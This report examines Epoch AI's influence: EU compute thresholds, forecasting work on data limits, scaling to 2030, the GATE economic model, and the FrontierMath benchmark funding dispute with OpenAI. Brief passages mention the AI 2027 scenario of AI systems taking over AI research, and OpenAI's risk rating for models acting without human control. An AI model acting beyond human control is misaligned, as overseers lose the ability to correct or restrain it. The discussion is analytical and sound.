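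Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because the existing one would catch too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They thought compute thresholds worked best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and suggested reviewing the number twice a year. They also considered setting it automatically at a tenth of the largest known training run. Using Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, that rule would set the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵. But it would let a leading company influence the threshold by choosing what to reveal, and if companies revealed nothing, the threshold would not keep up with the largest actual training runs.

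Better training methods, by contrast, reduce the compute needed for a given capability, by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year according to estimates Epoch AI cites. After three years, a capability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 1.7 × 10²⁴ at the slow rate and 6.7 × 10²² at the fast one. A regulator that wants to keep watching all models with that capability would have to lower the threshold, but the range in Epoch's figures is too wide to determine by how much. The figures are more useful to a regulator that only wants to follow the frontier, because growth in training compute is better measured than progress in methods.

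A broader objection, from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE (2025), is that compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Erben and colleagues accept that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, partly because some models now gain ability by reasoning for longer when they answer. They still consider training compute the best measure available before a model is released. The Commission's power to designate smaller models covers some cases that a threshold misses.

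The EU has been slow to act on this. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that a plan to update the threshold was due to go before the European AI Board, where member states are represented, in September 2025. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in MLex's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. He expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ in the following months.

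### Epoch's numbers in official documents

In its questions and answers, the European Commission cites Epoch's 2024 article when it says that training a model at the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP costs tens of millions of euros. Outsiders can check this figure against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million chip-hours to train. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $62 million. The run used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so 10²⁵ FLOP would cost around $16 million, at the low end of the Commission's range.

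The cost suggests that the rules will affect only rich companies. The same document says that "a handful of companies" develop models with systemic risk, but the 33 models on Epoch's list come from 12 developers, including Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The two counts measure slightly different things, because some of the 33 models may never have been on sale in the EU and one, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch listed it.

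The Joint Research Centre study relies on Epoch more heavily. Erben and colleagues use Epoch's data to show why training compute has grown and to check that the two ways of estimating it give similar answers. They also use it to predict how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by three dates up to August 2026. They warn that there could be hundreds by 2026, more than regulators could assess, and use this to support their case for a higher threshold. But their margins of error run from 25 models to 2,007. A regulator couldn't use a range that wide to decide how many people to hire, although even the low end exceeds the 10 to 20 models they wanted to cover.

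They also suggest using benchmark scores to catch developers who under-report their compute. If a model performed unusually well for its declared compute, the regulator would investigate. Epoch uses the same relationship between scores and compute to estimate the compute of closed models, and it has the same weakness here. An honest developer as efficient as DeepSeek could appear to be under-reporting. The test could justify asking for documents, but a penalty would need other evidence.

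Epoch AI recorded 107 notable mentions in the media and reports in 2025, twice as many as the year before. It highlights two from official bodies: the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* and a US Federal Reserve note, *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*. This is good evidence that institutions outside the AI field find Epoch's work usable, but not that their conclusions depend on it, since a report can cite a figure in passing.

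Epoch AI and Stanford's AI Index produced a joint report on development costs, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford told Epoch AI that his colleagues at the Index use Epoch's material extensively. If both sources give the same training cost, the two figures may therefore come from a single estimate.

### Advice to governments and the rule against recommendations

Epoch also advises officials directly. In 2025 its staff briefed members of the US Congress at an Aspen Institute conference and spoke separately to congressional staff and the British government's AI directorate, according to Epoch AI. This work was unpaid, but Epoch also held paid consultations with the EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and with the UK AI Security Institute. A British official, Mayank Adlakha, gave "support and input throughout" the project that produced the projections above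 10²⁶, according to the acknowledgements in Epoch AI's report.

Sevilla's work for the Joint Research Centre is the best-documented case of advice reaching the people who apply a law. The Joint Research Centre (2025) ran a pool of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025, in close collaboration with the AI Office. The experts' work informed the Commission's guidelines on which developers the rules cover. The European Commission says that under these guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. These sources don't show which parts of the guidelines, if any, came from Sevilla.

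Epoch AI says it doesn't lobby, and it has a rule against recommending policies. It concluded from its projections of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP that regulators would need either to expand their capacity or to raise the threshold regularly. In keeping with its rule, it left that choice to policymakers.

Sevilla's paper with Erben went further by recommending a specific threshold to the EU. It carries a disclaimer that authors may not agree with every claim and that their organisations do not endorse it, so Epoch can say it has kept its rule. But officials reading the paper will still see the name of Epoch's director on a recommendation to raise the threshold. Anyone who thinks 10²⁵ is right, or already too high, could fairly doubt that Epoch is neutral. Epoch could avoid the problem by applying the rule to its director's outside work on the same subjects, or by stating on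 its website that the rule does not cover such work.

Private advice is harder to judge, because outsiders can't check whether Epoch's confidential work for governments stopped at consequences.

### Praise for neutrality and repeated sources

Abi Olvera, of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, told Epoch AI that it is "highly trusted by all camps", at least in federal policy circles in Washington. The comment comes from Epoch's own survey of people who benefit from its work, from which Epoch chose to publish answers by ten people. One of them works for Coefficient Giving, Epoch's main funder, and another works for Google DeepMind, a client. A third is Bommasani, whose colleagues at the AI Index are also clients. None of the ten works for a government, and only Olvera comments on whether Epoch is impartial.

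Her remark may well be accurate, but citations from bodies such as the Federal Reserve are better evidence of trust, because Epoch did not ask for them. Still, citations show only that people find the figures credible. If everyone uses the same source because they trust it, an error in it will spread widely and few people will question it.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* predicts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch's projections and the Joint Research Centre study also predict rapid growth in the number of models passing compute thresholds. The three publications come from different institutions, but all take their historical data from Epoch. Comparing them is a useful check on their assumptions about future growth, but not on that data. If Epoch had missed many Chinese models, or set its estimates for closed models too high, all three would be wrong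 in the same direction. Some of the people also overlap, since Erben commented on a draft of Epoch's report and co-wrote the EU study with Sevilla.

The AI Act could provide the missing independent check of Epoch's estimates. Developers must tell the Commission when a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, so the AI Office should hold figures that Epoch has had to estimate. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models it classes as posing systemic risk. Comparing that list with Epoch's would show how many models Epoch had missed or wrongly included, even if the compute figures stayed confidential.

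## How forecasters use Epoch's figures

Forecasters extend Epoch AI's figures years into the future, so a small error in a growth rate matters much more to them than to regulators, who use the figures to work out which models exceed a threshold now.

Demand for such figures came first from Open Philanthropy, Epoch's main funder. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who then worked there, wrote a draft report on when developers could afford to train transformative AI. She estimated how much training compute it might need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then projected the price of compute, the efficiency of training methods and the amount developers would spend. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published a model of AI "takeoff", in which AI does a growing share of the work, including AI research, and so speeds up its own improvement.

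Both approaches need measured growth rates. Training compute would grow about 200,000-fold in five years at the rate OpenAI estimated in 2018, a doubling every 3.4 months, but about 1,000-fold at Epoch's later figure of fourfold growth a year. A forecaster who used OpenAI's rate would expect any given amount of compute years too early. Epoch supplied a better rate, along with estimates of how fast chips and training methods improve, and soon began publishing its own projections.

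### When human text runs out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compares the supply of public text written by people with the amount developers use for training. The figures here come from the paper's 2024 revision.

Epoch estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, with around 7,000 bytes of plain text on each. At four bytes a token, that makes roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each number raised the median to 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, but training on it repeatedly can be equivalent to having up to five times as much data. Together, these two adjustments leave about 400 trillion tokens.

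The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would grow 40-fold in a little over four years and use up the supply. The full model, which also allows for slower growth in compute, gives a median date of 2028 for reaching that limit, with a range from 2026 to 2032. A developer who trains a smaller model on extra data to make it cheaper to run would reach the limit about a year sooner.

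Villalobos and his co-authors did not expect AI progress to stop at that point. They considered data generated by AI models one of the best ways around the limit, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Developers have since trained reasoning models in much this way, so the date when text runs out matters less than it seemed to in 2022. It may still matter for other skills. The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities a model already learned from human text. If so, more reasoning training would not make up for a shortage of text.

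### Whether scaling can continue to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* asked in 2024 whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. Epoch estimated the largest training run that each of four possible limits would allow in 2030:

| Limit | Assumed supply | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
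| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delay | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Delay limits the size of a training run because some steps must wait for others to finish. A developer can save time by processing more text at once, but beyond a certain amount this helps little. Epoch concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be possible, and that power would be the first limit reached.

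Llama 3.1 405B needed about 27 MW to train, and the 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected chips to be four times as efficient by then, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW. Epoch thought US data centres could supply 30 GW for AI in 2030. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one run, it would have 8 GW for that run, more than the 6 GW needed.

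The 80% figure is the weakest assumption. According to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, AI companies split their power about equally between training, experiments and serving users. If the leading company used only a third of its share for the run, it would have about 3.3 GW, half of what it needed. A company could pause other work for a very important run, but it would give up revenue and research.

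Power supply has grown at least as fast as the study assumed. The study started from 3 GW of AI data centres in North America at the end of 2023 and implied about 6.5 GW two years later. Epoch estimated in January 2026 that all the AI chips sold so far needed over 10 GW, and about 72% of AI compute is in the United States, which suggests at least 7 GW there. But the study supports only fourfold annual growth in training compute to 2030, and Epoch now finds that it is growing fivefold. Starting from Grok 4, that rate would lead to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP by the end of 2030, above the study's highest estimate of what the power supply would allow.

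### The report for Google DeepMind

In 2025, Epoch AI published *AI in 2030*, a broader version of this work commissioned by Google DeepMind. It extends trends in compute, spending, data, power and benchmark scores to 2030. Epoch expected the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025, on hardware costing about $200 billion. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch's summary of the report, puts such a run at about 10²⁹ FLOP. That is only 200 times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, so the 1,000-fold increase must be relative to a smaller model.

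The report also explains that training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of chips by using a larger share of it each year. The largest runs used about 2.5% of installed computing power in 2025. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and installed capacity 2.3-fold, that share nearly doubles every year and would reach 100% in early 2031, unless runs became longer. The trend can therefore last until 2030, but probably not much beyond that.

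Epoch expected models to solve SWE-bench, a set of well-defined programming problems, in 2026, and FrontierMath as early as 2027. Models solved FrontierMath sooner than that. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The SWE-bench prediction can no longer be tested reliably on SWE-bench Verified, the version most developers use. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems and found that at least 59% of those audited had tests that reject correct solutions.

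Epoch underestimated progress on FrontierMath in this report, although readers might expect a report paid for by an AI company to exaggerate progress. Epoch argued that spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI could be justified. It also wrote that extending trends cannot show when AI will match skilled people at every mental task, because nobody has good tests for many of those tasks. Its economic claims were modest. Within desk-based research, Epoch expected AI assistants to raise productivity by at least 10% to 20%.

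### GATE and explosive growth

Epoch's boldest economic results come from GATE, a model of how AI automation could change the world economy. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop with three parts:

1. Spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software.
2. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks.
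3. AI and human labour, together with capital, produce output, and some of that output pays for more chips and research.

An imaginary planner decides how much to reinvest, with the aim of making people's consumption over time as valuable as possible.

In the second part, the share of automated tasks rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If automation began at 10²⁸ FLOP and was complete at 10³⁶, each tenfold increase in effective compute would automate another eighth of all tasks.

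The tasks AI can't do may hold back the whole economy. If AI could write unlimited software but not lay bricks, for example, the supply of new houses would still depend on bricklayers. GATE represents this with a number called ρ (rho), which is negative when tasks depend on one another and more negative when they do so more strongly. In the standard economic formula for combining tasks, if AI labour is unlimited and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, then:

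Largest gain in effective labour = (1 − f)^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

Here f is the share of tasks that are automated. With GATE's default ρ of −0.65, automating 30% of tasks multiplies effective labour by at most 2.5, automating 50% by at most 5.8, and automating 90% by at most about 345. Bottlenecks therefore limit the gains from partial automation, but the limit rises steeply as automation nears completion.

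"Explosive growth" usually means that the economy grows more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that with GATE's default settings, explosive growth requires automating 50% to 70% of tasks, but growth can pass 20% a year with only 30% automated. They then added three obstacles to the model: companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers cannot change jobs. Growth still reached 12% a year at 40% automation and became explosive near full automation.

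That is less surprising given that every version of GATE assumes enough compute eventually automates everything. Epoch also acknowledged in its launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), that the model lets software replace people in physical work without robots. But GATE leaves out any help AI might give to research outside AI, which would make growth faster.

The default settings also produce some plainly wrong numbers. The hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* said the figure for growth in 2027, 23%, nearly made them fall off their chairs, and Potlogea and Ho themselves think it extremely unlikely. The best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate project. Potlogea and Ho saw this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accepted that investors may know something the model leaves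 out. It seems more likely that the model leaves something out, since the gap remained very large when they added obstacles to investment. Epoch advises using GATE to see how the parts of the economy affect one another, not to make exact predictions.

### How others use the numbers

*Situational Awareness*, an influential essay series from June 2024, uses Epoch's estimates to argue that training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or slightly more than threefold. Its author, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later became an Epoch donor, assumed that training methods improve at a similar rate. Together, the two trends make effective compute grow tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4. Aschenbrenner's best guess was higher, at around 100,000-fold. He compared this growth with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likened to the difference between a preschooler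 and a bright high-school student. He concluded that another jump of that size could plausibly produce AI as capable as an expert by 2027.

Epoch's part of the argument has held up. Grok 4, released 28 months after GPT-4, used about 24 times as much compute, slightly ahead of Aschenbrenner's rate. But Epoch's data could not show what a model with 10,000 times the effective compute would be able to do. For that, Aschenbrenner relied on his own comparison with schoolchildren, and his date depends on it.

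The AI Futures Project uses Epoch's data more formally. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become far more capable than people. The scenario's forecast of this takeoff cites Epoch. Eli Lifland, a researcher there, told Epoch AI that the group used the ECI in its next model to estimate how fast AI software has been improving.

The Rosetta Stone paper estimated that rate at sixfold a year, though the estimate was very uncertain, whereas Epoch usually uses threefold. In a simplified calculation where training compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 30-fold a year with the first figure and 15-fold with the second. A capability that needed a million times today's effective compute would then arrive in about 4.1 years at the faster rate and 5.1 at the slower one. The gap can widen in a takeoff model, because faster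 software progress also brings forward the date when AI begins to speed up research.

Coefficient Giving uses Epoch's figures to decide how to spend its money. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs its AI governance and policy work, told Epoch that Coefficient Giving's AI grants depend heavily on when advanced AI will arrive. His colleagues have often used numbers from Epoch's reports in a new analysis of that question. Google DeepMind has also been adapting Epoch's method of combining benchmarks to forecast dangerous capabilities, although Rohin Shah, a researcher there, was not sure it would use the results.

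These forecasters have close ties to Epoch and to one another. Cotra and Davidson wrote their models at Epoch's main funder before joining Epoch's board, and GATE's treatment of automation draws on Cotra's report. Any agreement among their forecasts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between groups that had worked separately.

### Why forecasters with the same data disagree

Forecasters disagree about how long the trends will last. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues that spending on compute and research cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, so progress will slow unless AI can sustain its own progress by about then. *Slowdown After 2028* expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after some point between 2027 and 2029, so that scaling that takes six years at the recent pace would take 20 to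 25. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that chip sales have grown more slowly since 2024 than they did in 2023, which may be an early sign of such a slowdown.

Forecasters also disagree about how much AI can speed up AI research. In AI 2027, automated researchers improve the software so quickly that slow construction of data centres hardly matters. GATE cannot produce this unless the whole economy also grows implausibly fast, and some AI researchers consider the model too cautious for that reason. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* takes a middle position. Even with millions of virtual researchers, the work may go slowly if some of it can't be done in parallel, for example because everyone has to wait for the same experiment to finish.

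Forecasters also disagree about what to infer about the economy from benchmark scores. Ege Erdil, who worked at Epoch before co-founding Mechanize, has argued that AI able to replace human workers is decades away, because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. Lifland gives benchmarks more weight, and around the time of their debate he expected such AI in about 2031.

Erdil's long timeline does not mean that he expects AI to have little effect. He and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch's newsletter that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, and much less from research. That change could take years or decades as organisations adopt the technology. Josh You, also of Epoch, pointed out that some AI companies said in early 2025 they could keep increasing reinforcement learning at the current pace for only one or two more years before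 running short of compute.

Other Epoch staff expect faster change. In Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040*, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman extended current trends to economic growth of 10% by 2035, and joked that people in AI would think them insane for going so low. Their projection for 2040 was too extreme to trust. Potlogea and Ho think it is overconfident to put the chance of growth above 30% a year this century at less than 1% or more than 99%. Epoch's newsletter articles give their authors' own views, so someone who quotes one as "Epoch's forecast" may be quoting a view that half the staff reject.

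### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked people to forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. Epoch AI later reviewed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and most were fairly new to AI work. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. They were therefore far more worried about AI than the general public and expected faster progress.

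| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
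| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch judged the benchmark forecasts mostly accurate. They were very close for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but four of the five results came in above the median forecast, so even this group slightly underestimated progress. SWE-bench Verified was the exception, and its faulty tests may have held scores down. Epoch doubted this at the time because it thought only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. OpenAI's audit a few weeks later implied that at least 16% were.

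Revenue forecasts were the furthest off, and they were too low. The starting figure was out of date, but many respondents also assumed that revenue would only double or triple. Even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, that would have given at most $19.2 billion, whereas revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Epoch's report for Google DeepMind also assumed that revenue would triple each year, so its figure for 2025 was too low as well.

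Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for acting without human control, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Epoch counted the 30% forecast as an underestimate, though a single event can't show that it was wrong.

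Respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 made forecasts that were about as accurate overall as those of respondents who expected it later. A year of results therefore did little to show which group was right, especially if they disagree more about what benchmark scores lead to than about the scores themselves. Epoch is responding by collecting more data on AI's effects outside the laboratory, where respondents had less evidence to use and made some of their largest errors.

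## OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's best-known benchmark and one of the tests on which people forecast AI progress for 2025. Epoch introduced it in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for the problems, owned them and had access to the solutions.

### How FrontierMath works

Mathematicians write the problems specifically for the benchmark, so the problems should not already appear in textbooks or online. Other experts check them. More than 60 mathematicians worked on the first set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The problems cover most major branches of modern mathematics. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, and the hardest take several days.

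Epoch sorts the problems into four tiers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4, added in 2025, is research-level mathematics. About a quarter of the original problems were at the level of a mathematics olympiad for school pupils, so a low overall score could come mostly from the easier problems.

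The model submits its answer as a short Python function called answer(), which takes no input and returns the result, usually a whole number or an algebraic expression. Epoch's software gives the function 30 seconds to run and awards one point for a correct result and none otherwise. The model can run Python code while it works, but is limited to a million tokens per problem. Once it has used 660,000, the software makes it submit an answer.

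Automatic marking takes little effort and rules out lenient grading, but it depends on the stored answer and the wording of the question. Epoch has published 12 of the problems as examples. As first worded, the public problem PLD1 had the correct answer 281,718,171,540, a number no model would reach by luck, and several models gave it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch discovered in January 2026 that it had worded the problem wrongly and that those models had correctly answered the question as printed.

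Failed connections to a company's servers can also lower scores. When Epoch tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 10 of 290 problems in the lower tiers failed to complete even after at least ten retries. Epoch marked them wrong, which could have lowered the model's score by up to three percentage points.

### How OpenAI's role became public

Nat Friedman, a technology investor and former chief executive of GitHub, paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems.

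Before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, Epoch asked OpenAI for permission to reveal the company's involvement. Epoch did not have permission when it published the FrontierMath paper, so it did not mention OpenAI in the paper.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, and reported a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath. The previous best was 2.0%. OpenAI had shortly before given Epoch permission to disclose its support, and on the same day Epoch released a fifth version of the paper that thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch did not say that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark, or that it had the problems and solutions.

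Those facts came out a month later. In January 2025, a contractor who had worked for Epoch complained on LessWrong that information had been withheld from the mathematicians. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director and later a co-founder of Mechanize, apologized in reply. By 21 January, the business press had covered the dispute (Meyer 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). Within a few days, Epoch published a statement clarifying who owned the problems and who could see them.

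### The terms of the contract

These are the terms Epoch disclosed in its clarification:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Ownership | OpenAI owned all 300 problems |
| Problem statements | OpenAI could see all 300 |
| Solutions | OpenAI could see all except those to a 50-problem holdout set |
| Testing | Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results |
| Sharing | Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to give the problems or answers to anyone else |
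| Public disclosure | Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement |
| Contributors | Epoch could tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work |

Besiroglu wrote on LessWrong that OpenAI had also promised, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. A written promise would have been easier to enforce, but outsiders would still have struggled to check whether OpenAI had kept it.

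The holdout set offered less protection than Besiroglu's first explanation suggested. He described it as "unseen" by OpenAI and said it let Epoch verify scores independently. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, then said that Epoch was still developing it. Epoch confirmed this in its clarification and added that OpenAI would receive the statements of the 50 problems but not the solutions. A company with the statements could in principle hire mathematicians to solve the problems, but it could not simply copy Epoch's solutions into its training data.

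### What the mathematicians knew

The complaint that Epoch misled its contributors has the strongest support, and Epoch accepted it. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential. The Decoder reported that, according to the LessWrong post, most of them believed their work would stay private and only Epoch would use it.

Contributors might have decided differently if they had known who the sponsor was. Some might have refused to help an AI company build more capable models. Others may have thought they were helping to warn society about dangerous progress, and would have objected to giving a developer a target. Money could also have mattered, because Epoch paid roughly $300 to $1,000 a problem, and people often accept less from a charity than from a company like OpenAI.

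Besiroglu initially said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing who was paying. That explains why Epoch did not name OpenAI, but Epoch could still have told every contributor that the sponsor was an AI company. Mathematicians who objected to working for any AI developer could then have declined. Epoch's director later acknowledged that the organization had disclosed the funding only to contributors who asked.

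The contract also became a weaker excuse after 20 December, when Epoch publicly thanked OpenAI. Contributors still heard nothing from Epoch about the funding, according to a summary of the dispute by the EA Forum user bruce. None of this proves that Epoch kept quiet to recruit people who would otherwise have refused. The staff who recruited mathematicians may not have negotiated with OpenAI, and perhaps nobody was responsible for telling contributors. Either way, the mathematicians lost the chance to consider OpenAI's funding when deciding whether to contribute.

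### What the public knew

The public learned of OpenAI's involvement only after about six weeks, and learned what OpenAI owned or could access about a month later. Epoch had asked for permission to disclose the involvement before the November launch. Besiroglu accepted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness from the start.

This part of the deal was unwise for an organisation that promotes itself as a source of trustworthy evidence. Readers can allow for a conflict of interest if they know about it. Epoch accepted a clause that let its client, OpenAI, decide when they would find out, and OpenAI agreed to disclosure only when it was about to announce a record score on the test.

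OpenAI benefited from the delay. Over six weeks, FrontierMath gained a reputation as a private test that no company could prepare for, so o3's result looked like success on a test independent of OpenAI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of claims about human-level AI, told Fortune that OpenAI's presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful". He wanted the company to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch and whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about training when Meyer wrote the article.

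### OpenAI's exclusive access

Other AI companies had a different grievance. Epoch could test their models, but it could not give them the problems without OpenAI's written consent.

Having the problems helps a developer even if it never trains on them. A company trying out 50 small changes to its training methods, for example, could use its own copy of FrontierMath to test a model after each change and keep the changes that raise the score. A competitor that has to wait for Epoch to test its finished model learns only the final score. The promise not to train on the data would not rule out this use.

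OpenAI denied using the data this way for o3 or its predecessor, o1. OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese said the company downloaded FrontierMath long after fixing the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce, as bruce reports. This is plausible because OpenAI announced o3 only six weeks after Epoch introduced the benchmark. But his statement covered only those two models, and OpenAI has kept its access since.

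Later scores suggest that access was not essential to scoring well. In Epoch's own tests on the original version of the benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro solved 38% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 19% of Tier 4, although Google did not have OpenAI's access. Access may still have helped OpenAI's models, since nobody knows how they would have scored without it. In June 2025 Epoch AI conceded that the arrangement had "diminished confidence" in FrontierMath results for OpenAI's models.

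### Whether o3's score was inflated

OpenAI's reported score of 25.2% on FrontierMath was especially hard to trust because the holdout set did not exist yet. Glazer said that he believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test of the model.

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, Epoch published its test of the version of o3 that OpenAI had released that month on 18 April 2025. The model scored about 10%. The LessWrong essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out a similar gap for OpenAI's smaller o3-mini.

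| Model | OpenAI's result | Epoch's result |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 25.2% (version announced in December 2024) | About 10% (version released in April 2025) |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | Over 32%, with a Python tool | 11% |

Epoch suggested three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and make repeated attempts. OpenAI may also have given the model more computing power for each problem. It also seems to have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290.

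The difference in problems cannot explain the whole gap for o3. A score of 10% on 290 problems is about 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 had been among OpenAI's 180 problems, o3 would have scored only 16% on them, which leaves at least nine percentage points unexplained.

Computing power is the most likely explanation. OpenAI said it had tuned the released o3 for speed (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*). Epoch also apparently gave o3 only about 100,000 tokens per problem in April 2025. It raised the limit tenfold to a million that November because models kept running out.

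BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December announcement also included a lower result for o3, which matched Epoch's roughly 10%. OpenAI therefore did not hide how much the score depended on the settings, although it promoted the higher figure. The o3 model that customers bought in April performed much closer to the lower result.

o3's low score in Epoch's test is some evidence that OpenAI had not trained it on the answers. A model that has memorized a solution can reproduce it without a long attempt or special software, so if o3 had reached 25% by memorizing answers, it should have scored nearly as high in Epoch's test. The evidence is weaker because Epoch did not test the December version. A separate score on the 50 held-out problems would have been more direct evidence than the overall 10%.

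OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 28% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, not much less than its 32% overall. Epoch, however, found that o3-mini at medium effort did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. Extra computing power might help most on hard problems, which would narrow the difference between tiers, but Epoch said it did not know OpenAI's methods well enough to explain the discrepancy.

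Most likely, o3's score was real but misleading because OpenAI obtained it under more generous conditions than its customers or independent testers had.

### Tier 4 and its holdout set

OpenAI had commissioned harder problems before the January 2025 clarification. These became Tier 4, which Epoch completed that summer. Epoch says it developed or improved most of them at a symposium, where a panel of experts tested and approved them. It wanted problems that a model could not solve with a shortcut, such as finding a pattern in small cases and guessing the general answer.

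Epoch published two of the 50 problems and gave OpenAI another 28 with their solutions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch withheld both the statements and the solutions of the other 20. This gives more protection than the older holdout set did, since OpenAI cannot work on problems it does not have.

The first useful comparison came from GPT-5 Pro, a later OpenAI model. Over two runs it solved eight of the 48 private problems. Five were among the 20 that OpenAI had never received, and only three were among the 28 that it had:

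| Problems | Solved by GPT-5 Pro | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 28 available to OpenAI | 3 | 11% |
| 20 held out | 5 | 25% |

Eight solved problems are too few to show that the held-out set was easier for the model. But if OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, the 28 problems should have been easier, so the result is good evidence against significant cheating.

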